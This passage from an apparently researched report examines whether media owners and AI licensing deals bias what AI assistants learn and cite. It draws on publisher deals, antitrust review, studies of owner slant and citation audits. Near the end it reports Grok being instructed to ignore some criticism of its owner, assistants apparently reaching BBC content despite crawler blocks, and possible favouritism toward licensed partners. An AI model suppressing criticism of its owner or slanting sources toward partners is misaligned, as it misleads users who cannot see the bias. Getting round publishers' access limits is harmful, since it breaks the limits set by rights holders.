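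Of those 11, seven had already made deals with OpenAI when Alexa+ appeared, according to Press Gazette's list: the Associated Press, *Time*, *Business Insider*, *Politico*, Condé Nast, Hearst and Vox Media. The *Post*, Reuters, *Forbes* and *USA Today* had not. An owner's reluctance could explain why the *Post* signed with OpenAI later than most of the group. But it signed within two months of Alexa+ appearing, and the list still showed no OpenAI deal for the other three at the end of May 2026. This comparison is rough because Reuters has licensed its work to AI companies that it does not name.

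OpenAI (2025) described its licence from the *Post* as covering summaries, quotes and links in answers to relevant questions, and mentioned neither training nor exclusivity. Digiday's *What The Washington Post's deal with OpenAI says about the future* contrasted this with the Axel Springer deal, which openly included training. When Digiday asked whether its contracts had changed, OpenAI said that it receives a direct feed from its partners and that "post training" makes answers about a publisher's content more accurate. Post-training, the work done on a model after the main training run, includes fine-tuning, so OpenAI may be fine-tuning on partners' articles even where the announcement describes only display. However, OpenAI was describing its publisher deals generally, and the *Post* did not comment.

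Amazon then bought training rights from *The New York Times*, a competitor of its founder's newspaper. The May 2025 licence, for which Amazon pays a reported $20 million or more a year, covers training Amazon's own models, Axios reported. EMARKETER's *The New York Times cashes in on AI's hunger for premium news* said that the *Post* had no ties to Amazon's AI training at that time, which might help deflect antitrust scrutiny. EMARKETER gave no source for this. The claim is plausible given how Amazon described the *Post*'s role in Alexa+, but a newspaper and a company with a common owner could also agree on training without announcing it.

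Perplexity did not get early access to the *Post* either. It launched its first revenue-sharing programme in 2024 with publishers such as *Time* and *Der Spiegel*, but the *Post* did not join until its second, Comet Plus, more than a year later. Comet Plus gives subscribers and their AI assistants access to paywalled articles. *Perplexity launches AI subscription revenue-share scheme for publishers* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Perplexity shares 80% of the revenue with publishers, based on readers' visits, citations in answers and tasks that assistants carry out on their sites. CNN, Condé Nast, *Le Monde* and others joined at the same time as the *Post*, and nobody has reported separate terms for the *Post*.

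When Amazon launched AI-written podcasts in May 2026, it named the same 11 partners in the same order. The list omitted *The New York Times*, which had sold Amazon rights that included training. Amazon's list is therefore a poor guide to how much a publisher has sold.

Amazon has since become an investor in OpenAI too, under an agreement from February 2026. Bezos now has money, directly or through Amazon, in at least four competing makers of AI assistants, so he has no obvious reason to want the *Post* to withhold its articles from any of them.

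### CNN and the Ellisons

The Ellisons' interest in AI depends much more on one developer, OpenAI. Larry Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing power and is its partner in Stargate, a data-centre project. After Oracle announced large contracts with OpenAI and Nvidia in September 2025, his shares gained nearly $90 billion in value in a day, according to The American Prospect.

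He has also paid for much of his son's media business. The Economist's *America's new media moguls the Ellisons eye Warner Bros* reported that he put up most of the cash for David Ellison's takeover of Paramount. He personally guaranteed $40.4 billion of Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN (Grantham-Philips, 2025).

The family could in theory gain more than Bezos from withholding news. If keeping CNN's journalism from OpenAI's competitors added 0.1% to the value of Oracle's contracts, Larry Ellison's fortune could grow by more than any news licence fee. A thousandth of that one-day rise is $90 million, while Meta reportedly pays News Corp at most $50 million a year. But withholding one network's journalism is unlikely to add that much, because Google and Meta can get most of the same news elsewhere. Oracle also sells computing power to Meta, so weakening Meta would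 put some of Oracle's income at risk.

CNN's licences have so far gone to OpenAI's competitors. *Meta signs raft of AI content licensing deals* (Ponsford, 2025) lists CNN among the publishers supplying news to Meta's assistant in December 2025. Google followed with a contract on 15 October 2026, though it is unclear whether it covers training. It was CNN's first such partnership since Paramount completed the purchase, according to Reuters (via BNN Bloomberg). Press Gazette's list showed no OpenAI deal with CNN or CBS News at the end of May 2026.

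CNN may have had an earlier deal with Perplexity. Tobitt reported in October 2025 that CNN had signed up for Comet Plus. But when CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026, it said the two companies had tried to reach a deal the previous year and had not agreed on terms. Both accounts could be right if the failed talks were about a wider licence, or if CNN withdrew from Comet Plus before the details were settled. Neither company has publicly explained the difference.

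The Google deal is weaker evidence about the Ellisons than its date suggests. CNN announced it nine days after the purchase closed, and a multi-year contract with a company of Google's size usually takes months to negotiate. American antitrust law also restricts a buyer from directing a target's business before closing. CNN's previous management therefore probably made most of the decisions. David Ellison evidently didn't stop the deal, but that is little evidence of what he would have chosen. CNN told Reuters it was still talking to other companies, and the next licences CNN and CBS sign will be better evidence of his preferences.

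### The Justice Department's review

The Warner Bros. Discovery merger gave the American government a chance to consider whether a family heavily invested in AI computing would have reason to withhold CNN's journalism or Warner's films from some AI developers. The government has not published any conclusions on this question.

The Justice Department closed its investigation on 12 June 2026, after eight months and more than two million documents. It imposed no conditions on the $110 billion purchase, as Axios' *DOJ approves Paramount Skydance-Warner Bros. Discovery merger* (2026) reported. In its closing statement, the Department of Justice gave reasons for three markets:

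- **Subscription streaming.** Paramount+ and Warner's HBO Max and discovery+ have fewer subscribers than the three largest services, so the department expected the combined company to compete with those services more strongly.
- **Traditional television channels.** Viewers are leaving cable, and streaming services now bid against channels for sport, news and political commentary.
- **Cinema films.** Amazon, Netflix, Apple and smaller studios compete with the traditional ones, and several have recently made successful films with large budgets.

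The law firm Weil considered it unusual for the department to credit a merger with increasing competition instead of merely finding no likely harm.

The statement does not mention AI, training data, Oracle or CNN. It discusses news only as one kind of live programming that channels and streaming services compete to show. The statement is a short summary of a confidential investigation, so the department may have looked at AI and found nothing worth reporting. But the statement addresses several other objections to the merger, including one about the pay of creative workers, so it would probably have mentioned a serious inquiry into training data.

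The department did examine whether the merged company would keep its films and series for its own streaming services. It thought this unlikely because Paramount and Warner had always licensed their work widely. It added that studios that license a film exclusively to one streaming service usually move it to another when the term ends.

This reasoning applies only partly to AI. CNN also has a record of selling to AI developers, but a much shorter one. An exclusive licence for training would also do more lasting harm to rivals than one for streaming. A streaming service can no longer show a film once it moves to another service, but a developer that had the first exclusive licence would still benefit from its training after competitors got the same material.

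Films may matter more here than news. The merged company owns the Paramount and Warner libraries, which include *The Godfather*, *Top Gun*, *Casablanca*, *Harry Potter* and *Batman*, according to Newser's *Ellisons Could Soon Control a Massive Media Empire*. A century of professionally made film is harder for the developer of a video generator to replace than CNN's reports are for the developer of a chatbot. Neither Paramount nor Warner has announced a licence that lets OpenAI train on these films.

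Twelve state attorneys general and the Writers Guild of America sued to stop the merger after the federal review ended. Manfredi (2026) reported in *David Ellison Says Paramount-WBD Lawsuit Is About CNN, Shares His Politics* that Ellison responded that the lawsuit was really about politics and CNN. CBS News, which Paramount owns, reported in *Paramount Skydance reaches antitrust deal with states over Warner Bros. Discovery purchase* that the states later settled, which cleared the way for the purchase.

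### TBPN

OpenAI's purchase of the talk show TBPN, announced on 2 April 2026, is the only case here in which an AI developer owns the outlet itself. The show's hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, broadcast live for three hours every weekday. The companies did not disclose the price, but the *Financial Times* put it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Everything-PR News' *TBPN Explained* (2026).

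Training data is an unlikely motive for OpenAI's purchase of TBPN. At three hours a day for 250 days a year, the show produces 750 hours of talk annually. At 12,000 tokens an hour, that is 9 million tokens, less than a millionth of a training run of 10 trillion. The show also had no deep archive, because its daily live format was only a year old when OpenAI bought it. For a reported fee of more than $250 million over five years, which may be of the same order as the price of TBPN, News Corp gave OpenAI access to decades of articles from many newspapers.

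A collection that small could still be useful for fine-tuning, for example to teach a voice assistant how people interrupt each other. OpenAI has not announced any such plan. Its ownership of TBPN also does not keep the show from Google and xAI, whose platforms carry the recordings.

OpenAI promised TBPN editorial independence but made no comparable promise about data. For example, it did not commit to license the show to other developers on equal terms or to avoid training on it.

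TBPN's place in the company suggests that OpenAI wanted it for help with communications. The show reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and its hosts also help with OpenAI's communications and marketing off the air. This may make the editorial promise harder to keep, since the same people present a programme about the technology industry and promote one of its largest companies. The arrangement probably has almost no effect on training data.

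### *Le Monde* and Mistral

The French telecommunications billionaire Xavier Niel became one of *Le Monde*'s main shareholders in 2010, though he has since transferred his shares to a fund meant to protect the newspaper's independence. He was also among the first investors in the French AI developer Mistral in 2023, and his company Iliad helped to finance Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris. The size of his stake in Mistral is not public.

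*Le Monde* licensed its articles to OpenAI in March 2024, to Perplexity in May 2025 and to Meta in December 2025. Press Gazette's list included no deal between *Le Monde* and Mistral as of the end of May 2026. Mistral instead bought access for its assistant, Le Chat, to text stories in six languages from Agence France-Presse, which Niel does not own.

Mistral may have worse access to *Le Monde* than its American competitor OpenAI. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the newspaper's site admitted OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. If Mistral's crawler is among those blocked, the company lacks even the access that a free website gives by default, despite Niel's investment.

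The case is good evidence that Niel's investments did not determine where *Le Monde* sold its content. It is weaker evidence of what Niel wanted, because the newspaper has strong protections against its shareholders and its managers may never have asked him.

### Could secret terms still favour the owner's company?

The *Post* and *Le Monde* both sold content to competitors of the AI companies in which Bezos and Niel had invested, and CNN sold content to competitors of Oracle's largest AI customer. These sales are fairly strong evidence against outright withholding, since even one sale to a rival is inconsistent with it. X, by contrast, bans outside developers from training on its content, so Musk's company keeps the whole benefit.

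This difference fits the earlier arithmetic on small stakes, but it has other possible explanations. Nobody else can supply X's posts, which would make withholding them more attractive under any owner. The *Post* reportedly lost about $100 million in 2024, and a newspaper losing that much may sell to whoever will pay, whatever its owner's other interests. These are also only a few outlets, and all have famous owners whose dealings reporters watch closely. The owner of a small trade publisher could turn away a developer without anyone noticing.

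The evidence against favourable terms is much weaker. A newspaper could give one developer a lower price, a longer archive, permission to fine-tune or a faster feed while still selling something to everyone else. Announcements seldom include such details, and sometimes even the number of deals is uncertain. Columbia University's Tow Center counted 13 publishers with AI licences to Amazon, according to Digiday's *Publishers rate Big Tech's AI licensing deals*, while Amazon claims more than 200. Part of the gap may come from counting local newspapers separately or by owner, but with a gap that large, there could be many terms that outsiders have never seen.

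A small advantage in timing could matter more than a discount. If the *Post* sent its election results to Alexa+ ten minutes before ChatGPT, Amazon would have the better product for those ten minutes, on a night when many people were asking about the results. The newspaper could do this without breaking a promise, and Amazon and OpenAI could both still truthfully announce that they had a licence.

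## How far do owners shape what their media publish?

An owner who sells articles to every AI developer can still influence what models learn by changing the articles. Economists and political scientists have studied owners' influence on the news for decades. Some found almost no influence, while others found that a new owner changed a channel's political slant within a few years.

### Newspapers and their readers

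The best-known evidence that owners matter little comes from *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010). Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for phrases that one American party used much more than the other in Congress in 2005. Republicans, for example, said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then counted 1,000 such phrases in the news coverage of 433 daily newspapers, which had 74% of the country's daily circulation. The more often a newspaper used the Republicans' phrases, the further to the right they placed it.

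Readers' politics explained about 22% of the variation in slant among newspapers in the same state. The owner's identity explained about 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the margin of error allows for as much as 13%. Newspapers with the same owner resembled each other somewhat, mainly because owners tend to buy newspapers in the same region. Political donations by the owning companies and their executives did not predict slant.

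Gentzkow and Shapiro attribute this to what readers will buy. Within a single city, right-leaning newspapers sold better in Republican neighbourhoods and left-leaning ones in Democratic neighbourhoods. From these sales they estimated the most profitable slant for each newspaper, and the average newspaper was close to it. Moving one standard deviation away from that slant (roughly the typical distance between a newspaper and the average) would cost a newspaper about 18% of its profit after variable costs. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that owners lose substantial profit if their newspapers express politics that readers dislike.

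Newspapers could also produce this pattern by shaping their readers' politics. To check this, Gentzkow and Shapiro used local church attendance, which predicts how people vote but which a newspaper can hardly change. They still found the link between readers' politics and slant.

A few owners can strongly influence their newspapers without much effect on an average over hundreds of papers. Suppose one newspaper in twenty has an owner who pushes it a standard deviation to the right, and no other owner interferes. Ownership would then explain only about 5% of the variation in slant, close to what Gentzkow and Shapiro found. Their result is good evidence that most owners did not impose their politics on the news, but some may have.

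### Sinclair and Bolloré

Sinclair Broadcast Group, an American company whose stations have a reputation for conservative coverage, is a likely example of an owner that shapes what its stations broadcast. On 1 September 2017 it bought the stations of Bonten Media Group, ten of which produced their own news. Political scientists compared these stations with others in the same seven markets before and after the purchase, using transcripts from June to December 2017. The transcripts came from a collection of 7.4 million short segments from 743 stations. All the stations in a market served the same audience and could report the same events, so a change at Sinclair's stations alone probably came from the new owner.

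| Measure | Change at the purchased stations, compared with others in the same markets |
|---|---|
| National politics | +3 percentage points of airtime, or about 54 seconds in a half-hour programme |
| Local politics | −1.5 percentage points, or about 27 seconds |
| Political slant | To the right by about one standard deviation |
| Audience | About 600 fewer households per programme (2.5%), which could be chance |

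The shift to the right was large for local television, where stations sound much alike, but small on the scale that measures how far apart members of Congress are. The audience figures cover only the first months, and viewers may take longer to notice a change and leave. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer drew about 7,000 fewer households than their local competitors, but Sinclair may have bought stations that already had smaller audiences.

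Dyer, Lang and Oh (2025), in *Media Conglomeration, Local News, and Capital Market Consequences*, also found a substantial drop in coverage of local companies after Sinclair took over stations. The effects of a takeover depend on who the buyer is as well as its size. Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray now control 40% of local television news stations in the United States, and Chicago Booth's *How Media Consolidation Affects the News You See* describes research that found different effects among the three.

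In France, the billionaire Vincent Bolloré took over the Canal+ Group, including the news channel now called CNews, in 2015. Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2022), in *Hosting Media Bias*, compared the group's channels with others before and after the takeover. Radical-right guests' share of CNews's airtime rose by nearly 15 percentage points from 2013–14, when it was 7.4%, to 2019–20. This change was much larger than the one at Sinclair's stations, but it happened over several years instead of four months.

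The result depended partly on which guests the researchers counted. French rules on political balance had mostly concerned politicians' speaking time, so a channel could comply while filling its programmes with sympathetic commentators. In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, the researchers explained that they therefore also classified non-politicians, using lists of think-tank contributors, speakers at party events and people who had endorsed presidential candidates. Their data included almost 260,000 guests. When they counted activists and commentators as well as politicians, the radical right's time on Bolloré's channels doubled relative to other channels, according to the University of Mannheim's *After Takeover, French TV Channels Broadcast 50% More Far-Right Opinions*.

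CNews has since become France's most watched news channel, so the change may have suited Bolloré's business as well as his politics. French viewers' changing tastes are unlikely to explain the whole shift, given the comparison with other channels, but Bolloré may have spotted an audience that his competitors were neglecting.

### Coverage of the owner's own business

Owners seem to have more influence over news about their own companies. The American Telecommunications Act of 1996 loosened the limits on how many television stations a company could own. Gilens and Hertzman (2000), in *Corporate ownership and news bias*, compared coverage of this change in newspapers whose owners stood to gain from it with coverage in newspapers whose owners did not, and found substantial differences. According to Gentzkow and Shapiro's summary, newspapers whose owners stood to gain covered the law more favourably.

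The same law gave broadcasters free use of additional airwaves, which the government valued at between $11 billion and $70 billion. *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?* (Snider and Page, 2003) examined newspaper editorials about this provision. All the newspapers whose owners earned more than 20% of their revenue from television supported it, and all the others opposed it.

The perfect split is somewhat suspect. Snider and Page acknowledge that the 20% cutoff divided the editorials neatly and that a 10% cutoff would have given a weaker result. Many of the opponents were also prominent national newspapers, such as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, whose editors may have been more independent regardless of how much their owners earned from television.

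Snider and Page also looked at the television networks' news. Between about 1990 and mid-1994, ABC, CBS and NBC mentioned high-definition television in 37 stories. From mid-1994, when broadcasters got the free airwaves into the bill, Snider and Page found no network story about the dispute until the day Congress passed the law. Yet Bob Dole, a leading presidential candidate, had delayed the bill for a month over the free airwaves. The networks replied that the subject was not newsworthy, although NBC's president described it to fellow broadcasters as "the fight of our lives".

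A single law with so much money at stake may be exceptional. The broadest recent evidence on how newspapers cover companies tied to them comes from Italy, where industrial groups own many newspapers. *Ownership ties, conflict of interest, and the tone of news* draws on about 123,000 articles. Newspapers wrote more about companies tied to them by ownership, and used significantly fewer negative and uncertain words about them. The effect grew with the size of the stake and was weaker at newspapers with better reputations.

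Even a well-regarded newspaper may be influenced by its owner. Kedia and Kim (2024) found in *Impact of Media Ownership on News Coverage* that after Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought *The Wall Street Journal* in 2007, the newspaper's tone towards News Corp's competitors became significantly more negative relative to that of *The New York Times*. The *Times* is an imperfect comparison because its owner also competes with News Corp and could have changed its own coverage. Archer and Clinton studied political news in the same two newspapers, using every front-page story and editorial over 27 months. They found that politics took up more of the *Journal*'s front page after the sale, relative to the *Times*, but no more of its editorial page.

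### Why do the results differ?

Much of the difference comes from what the audience notices and cares about. A conservative reader quickly sees that a newspaper has moved left and may cancel the subscription. Few people cancel because a report on broadcasting rules omitted an objection, and most would never learn of the omission, but the owner might gain millions from a favourable law. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite the Telecommunications Act as a case where ownership can matter even though it does not predict a newspaper's general slant.

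Television owners also have more freedom than newspaper owners to shape political coverage. Viewers get politics together with the weather, sport and traffic, so they may keep watching a station whose political coverage they like less. A company with many stations can also make one political segment and broadcast it on all of them. In the first version of their paper, Gentzkow and Shapiro found little evidence that newspaper chains made their news more uniform to save money. This may be partly because newspapers had long bought national stories from agencies such as the Associated Press, whose articles Gentzkow and Shapiro tried to exclude.

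Most American newspapers in 2005 had no local daily competitor, but their slant still followed their readers' views. This weakens the case that competition is what limits owners' influence, because owners should then have the most influence where readers have no alternative. Even a newspaper with no competitor loses sales if people stop buying newspapers.

Press freedom may matter more. *Media Ownership and News Coverage of International Conflict* compares countries and reports that market pressure drives coverage more where the press is free, while common ownership matters more where it is not. French television is between these cases because the press is free, but broadcasters need a licence and the number of channels is limited. A dissatisfied viewer therefore has fewer alternatives than someone who reads newspapers online.

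### Orders, hiring, guesswork and shared content

Direct orders are the easiest form of influence to document. Sinclair required its stations to carry "must-run" segments, many featuring Boris Epshteyn, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. In 1996, some American news anchors read appeals that the industry's lobby had written against charging broadcasters for the airwaves. These appeals ran after the news and were openly one-sided, so they probably misled fewer viewers than a slanted report would have.

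An owner can achieve more by choosing the staff. Cagé and colleagues found that after Bolloré's takeover, hosts were more likely to leave channels that had previously been further to the left. Hosts who changed employers also kept some of their own slant. A later version of the study, *Political Bias in the Media*, uses thousands of such moves to separate two explanations for a channel's politics. If hosts keep inviting the same mix of guests after they move, the channel's politics depend on whom it hires, whereas hosts whose guests change to match the new channel's are complying with its editorial line.

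CNews also hired people from outside French journalism. In 2025 it recruited Xenia Fedorova, who had run the French branch of the Russian state broadcaster RT before it was banned, according to ThePrint. An owner can shape coverage through such appointments without dictating what anyone says on air.

Staff may also guess what the owner wants. This influence is the hardest to prove because a reporter who decides not to propose a story leaves no record. The networks' silence about the airwaves could equally have come from such guesses or from a quiet instruction. Snider and Page point out that broadcasters' staff could hardly have missed their employers' interest. When members of Congress toured television stations, the industry's lobby advised managers to have employees explain how much new equipment would cost.

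Finally, an owner can change the news just by cutting costs. After Sinclair bought Bonten's stations, coverage of foreign policy and of scandals around Trump rose by similar amounts, though the scandals were awkward for a conservative company. Coverage of crime did not rise, even though crime stories might have helped conservative candidates. National stories can run on every station, while each crime story needs a local reporter. Sinclair was therefore probably trying, at least in part, to save money, and an owner with no political views might have made many of the same changes.

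### What carries over to AI?

An owner can affect training data indirectly, by changing what its outlets publish, or directly, by changing how a developer selects sources. The media studies measured published news, so they are relevant to the indirect effect. They only suggest what might happen when an owner influences source selection, because none of them covered an AI developer.

One outlet is a tiny part of a training run, so most changes in its coverage will have little effect on a model. The hypothetical newspaper archive described earlier made up 0.05% of the run. If a new owner changed 3% of the articles, as Sinclair changed 3% of airtime, the altered text would be 0.0015% of the run. On national politics, articles from thousands of other outlets would far outnumber the altered ones.

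The share can be much larger on a narrow subject. Suppose only 200 articles discuss a proposed broadcasting rule, and newspapers owned by a company with a stake in the rule published 80 of them. A model trained on all 200 would get 40% of its news about the rule from that company. The kind of bias Gilens and Hertzman found is therefore more likely to survive in a model than a general left or right lean. It could still fade if the training data also included the text of the rule, the parliamentary debate and critics' blogs.

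Content that an owner runs across many outlets may lose much of its influence when it is used to train a model. When Sinclair sent a segment to all of its stations, then 193 of them, viewers in many cities heard the same commentary. If transcripts of those broadcasts reached a training collection, deduplication might keep only one. The collection would still lack the reports on local government that the stations no longer made.

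Those missing reports are a loss for every developer, including those with no connection to Sinclair. Slanted articles on the open web also affect every developer, because any crawler can collect them. An owner who changes what an outlet publishes may spread a point of view through many companies' models, but this gives the owner's AI company no advantage over rivals unless the owner also grants it an exclusive licence or blocks other crawlers.

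Grounding dilutes a single outlet's coverage far less than training does. If an assistant bases an answer on five retrieved articles, each supplies a fifth of the material on average, and a slanted article can affect answers on the day it appears. Someone asking about a town with one remaining news site may get only that site's version.

Owners could plausibly influence an AI developer directly in each of the ways they influence newsrooms. The owner could order engineers to give a source more weight or hire a head of data who already prefers it. Engineers could also guess what would please the owner and act on it. If xAI's account is right, the employee behind Grok's instruction to ignore certain criticism of Elon Musk acted much like a journalist who protects the owner without being asked. Cost could also lead a developer to use text it already owns, since obtaining comparable text from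 others takes money and lawyers.

The main restraint on newspaper owners is that readers can see a paper's slant and stop buying it. This restraint is weaker for AI developers because an assistant's users cannot see the mixture of data behind its answers. Users would probably notice if the answers became openly partisan, but they would be much less likely to notice that the assistant gave little information about a lawsuit against the owner's company, because they have no complete account to compare it with. Gentzkow and Shapiro's reassuring result is therefore a poor guide to how developers choose data, and the studies of business interests are a better one.

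Snider and Page argue that owners have most reason to introduce bias where nobody can detect it. They write that media owners would be showing "extreme altruism" if they could safely use the news for their own ends and never did. They infer that the problem is larger than the visible cases show, and that the fight over the airwaves became public only because the stakes were so high and time was short.

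A data mixture is about as hidden as an editorial decision can be, so their argument applies to it with some force. But the argument is very hard to refute, since someone who accepts it can explain any lack of evidence as successful concealment. It also assumes that the owner has something to gain. Bloomberg chose all the training data for its own model, out of public view, yet the training run included less than one full pass through its journalists' work.

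The Italian newspapers favoured a company more when the ownership stake was larger, which is consistent with the contrast between Jeff Bezos, who owns less than a tenth of Amazon, and Musk, who controls both X and xAI. Newspapers with good reputations favoured their owners' companies less. An AI developer whose customers include banks and hospitals also has a reputation for accuracy to protect, but it risks that reputation only if outsiders can find out how it chose its sources.

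## Do AI systems favour their owners' and partners' sources?

Academic researchers, a think tank and several marketing companies have counted the links in AI assistants' answers since 2024. These counts measure grounding, meaning the sources an assistant draws on when it answers, rather than the contents of its training data. They also cover licensed partners much better than owners. For example, none of the audits described here includes Amazon's Alexa+, where favouritism towards Jeff Bezos's *Washington Post* would be most likely to appear.

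### Which chatbots cite the BBC?

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote multiple-choice questions about details, such as a number or a place, in articles that the BBC had just published in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions with web search switched on and instructions to cite its sources.

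| Chatbot | Answers citing the BBC | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 28.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0% | 90.4% |

The researchers also tested two Gemini models, which answered 95.6% and 93.7% of the questions correctly. The models' links pass through a Google address that hides the final page, so the researchers could not trace their sources in the same detail.

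Every question came from a BBC article, but Claude answered nine in ten correctly without ever citing the BBC, evidently because other sites carried the same facts. The multiple-choice format also made the questions easier. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points.

Suzgun and colleagues attribute the differences in citation largely to legal constraints and crawling practices. The BBC blocks AI crawlers and has threatened Perplexity with legal action, so developers that respect its wishes will cite it less. Grok may cite the BBC more often because its crawling is looser, not because its search is better. The researchers cite a report by the security company DataDome that one request for Grok to open a page led to 16 visits from 12 internet addresses, none of which identified itself as xAI's. The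 report does not establish how Grok obtained the BBC's articles.

Grok's results do not suggest that it favours X, the platform of its owner, Elon Musk. It relied heavily on the BBC in five of the six languages. But the questions were about details in news articles, and a chatbot has little reason to cite posts on X for those. A fairer test would use questions about public opinion or very recent events, for which posts on X are most useful.

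A chatbot can also neglect sources for reasons unrelated to any deal. English Wikipedia was the most cited site in answers to Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet, and all six chatbots were least accurate in Hindi. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but English sources gave 10–12%, and models used the English figures. The search systems apparently found English pages more easily, which put Hindi publishers at a disadvantage regardless of who owned them.

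### Licensed and blocked outlets in Britain

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 randomly generated news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews in October and November 2025. Google produced an overview for only 61 of them. The table shows ChatGPT's results from IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) alongside each outlet's position towards OpenAI at the time.

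| Outlet | Position towards OpenAI | ChatGPT answers using it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian* | Licensed | 58% |
| *The Sun* | Licensed, through News Corp | 1% |
| *The Telegraph* | No known licence | 4% |
| GB News | No known licence | 3% |
| *Daily Mail* | No known licence | 0% |
| BBC | Blocks AI crawlers | 0% |

A licence doesn't guarantee a large share, since *The Sun* appeared in only one answer in a hundred. Reuters was ChatGPT's second most used source even though it had announced no deal with OpenAI. Some of the unlicensed outlets may have blocked OpenAI's search crawler, which would explain their low figures even if OpenAI didn't favour its partners.

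Google's products provide better evidence that blocking matters. AI Overviews used the BBC as a source in 52.5% of answers, while Gemini never did. Google built both products, and the BBC was equally popular in both cases, but publishers could use Google-Extended to block Gemini and not AI Overviews.

Blocking crawlers does not always work. Perplexity used the BBC in 36% of its answers, even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that Perplexity said it respects robots.txt but also works with outside crawlers, and that it has since changed its agreements with them.

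A high share of links for a partner does not prove favouritism. *The Guardian*, which OpenAI pays, received 27% of ChatGPT's links to publishers, according to Tobitt. But it received 37% on Gemini, and Google did not announce a partnership with it until December 2025, after the test. *The Guardian* is popular and free to read, and questions about national politics and celebrities suit a national newspaper. Any of these factors could produce a high share on both systems.

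The BBC's absence also raises *The Guardian*'s share. Suppose an assistant gives 41% of its news links to the BBC, as AI Overviews did, and 16% to *The Guardian*. If the BBC blocks the assistant and the remaining outlets keep their relative shares, *The Guardian*'s share rises to 16 ÷ 59, or 27%, even though the assistant treats the newspaper no better than before. *The Guardian*'s share in ChatGPT is also 27%.

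Small changes in access can therefore have large effects when one outlet gets so many of the links. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, Nielsen (2026) calculated a standard index of market concentration from IPPR's figures. All four tools were far more concentrated than any way Britons reached online news in 2017, including search engines and social media. Nielsen acknowledges that the comparison is rough, because the older data mostly tracked real users, while IPPR's came from test prompts.

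### One publisher on two versions of ChatGPT

*ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, a German study by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, comes closer to isolating a licence's effect because it compared two ways of using OpenAI's models. The researchers asked for news through ChatGPT's website and through the programming interface that other companies use to build products on the models. They collected more than 24,000 answers over five weeks, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

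| Sources | Share of citations on the website | Share through the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| *Welt* and *Bild*, owned by Axel Springer | about 13% | 2% |
| Public broadcasters | 34.6% | 12.2% |

Axel Springer, which owns *Welt*, is an OpenAI partner. *Welt* was the most cited source on the ChatGPT website but only the 61st most cited through the API. Popularity alone cannot explain this gap, since *Welt* has the same readers in both cases. The website cites well-known outlets more often in general, but Axel Springer's share of citations was more than six times as high there as through the API, compared with nearly three times for public broadcasters.

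Either favouritism or the contract would explain the difference. Axel Springer and OpenAI announced summaries for ChatGPT users, so OpenAI may not have had permission to supply the same articles to other companies' products. In that case the software could treat every available article alike and still cite *Welt* much more often on the website. The researchers examined whether ChatGPT systematically favours licensed publishers. They found more licensed outlets on the website but no clear or consistent pattern in its use of traditional news outlets.

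### Does the advantage follow the licence?

If licensing deals affect citations, partners should do better on the assistant whose developer signed the deal than on others, whereas popularity alone should help them equally on every assistant. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) made this comparison by matching 129.3 million citations that seven AI search products produced in June 2026 to 91 licensing deals covering 314 publishers' sites.

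On ChatGPT, cited pages from publishers that had signed only with OpenAI received an average of 112% more citations than those from unlicensed news publishers. On the other platforms, the same publishers' advantage averaged 45%, presumably because of their size and reputation. They therefore received about 46% more citations per cited page on ChatGPT than their success elsewhere would predict (2.12 ÷ 1.45 = 1.46). Google's partners had no such advantage on Google's products, and Perplexity's had almost none on Perplexity.

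This is the strongest sign of a partner effect in any of the audits, but publishers' own choices could have caused it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found several OpenAI partners whose sites allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked others. Blocking would lower those publishers' citations on competing platforms and make ChatGPT's citation rate look high by comparison. The data also cover only one month and don't include how often assistants cited these publishers before they signed. OtterlyAI sells software for monitoring AI citations, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

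BuzzStream, which sells software for publicity campaigns, reached the opposite conclusion from about four million citations in *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* It found that OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, but attributed this to their prominence, because seven of the ten most cited news sites in its whole collection belonged to OpenAI partners. It also found no Gemini answer that cited the Associated Press, although the AP sells Google a real-time feed for Gemini. However, Gemini could use the feed without showing a link, or cite another newspaper's copy of an AP story, which weakens this evidence.

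The type of question also affects which publishers are cited. In OtterlyAI and PressRanger's data, best-product lists, buying guides and reviews made up 58.8% of the citations to licensed publishers, while dated news articles made up 5.1%. A publisher with a large product-review site could therefore appear to benefit from its licence when it is cited only because its reviews answer shoppers' questions. IPPR's questions about the news would give a different ranking.

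Partners were more dominant in an earlier, much smaller test. On 1 November 2024, the day after OpenAI introduced search in ChatGPT, a journalist at the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, asked it about the coming election. Only 32 of the first 100 links led to sites without an OpenAI deal, Poynter (2024) reported. ChatGPT could find the *South Florida Sun-Sentinel* but declined to give excerpts from it because the newspaper was suing OpenAI.

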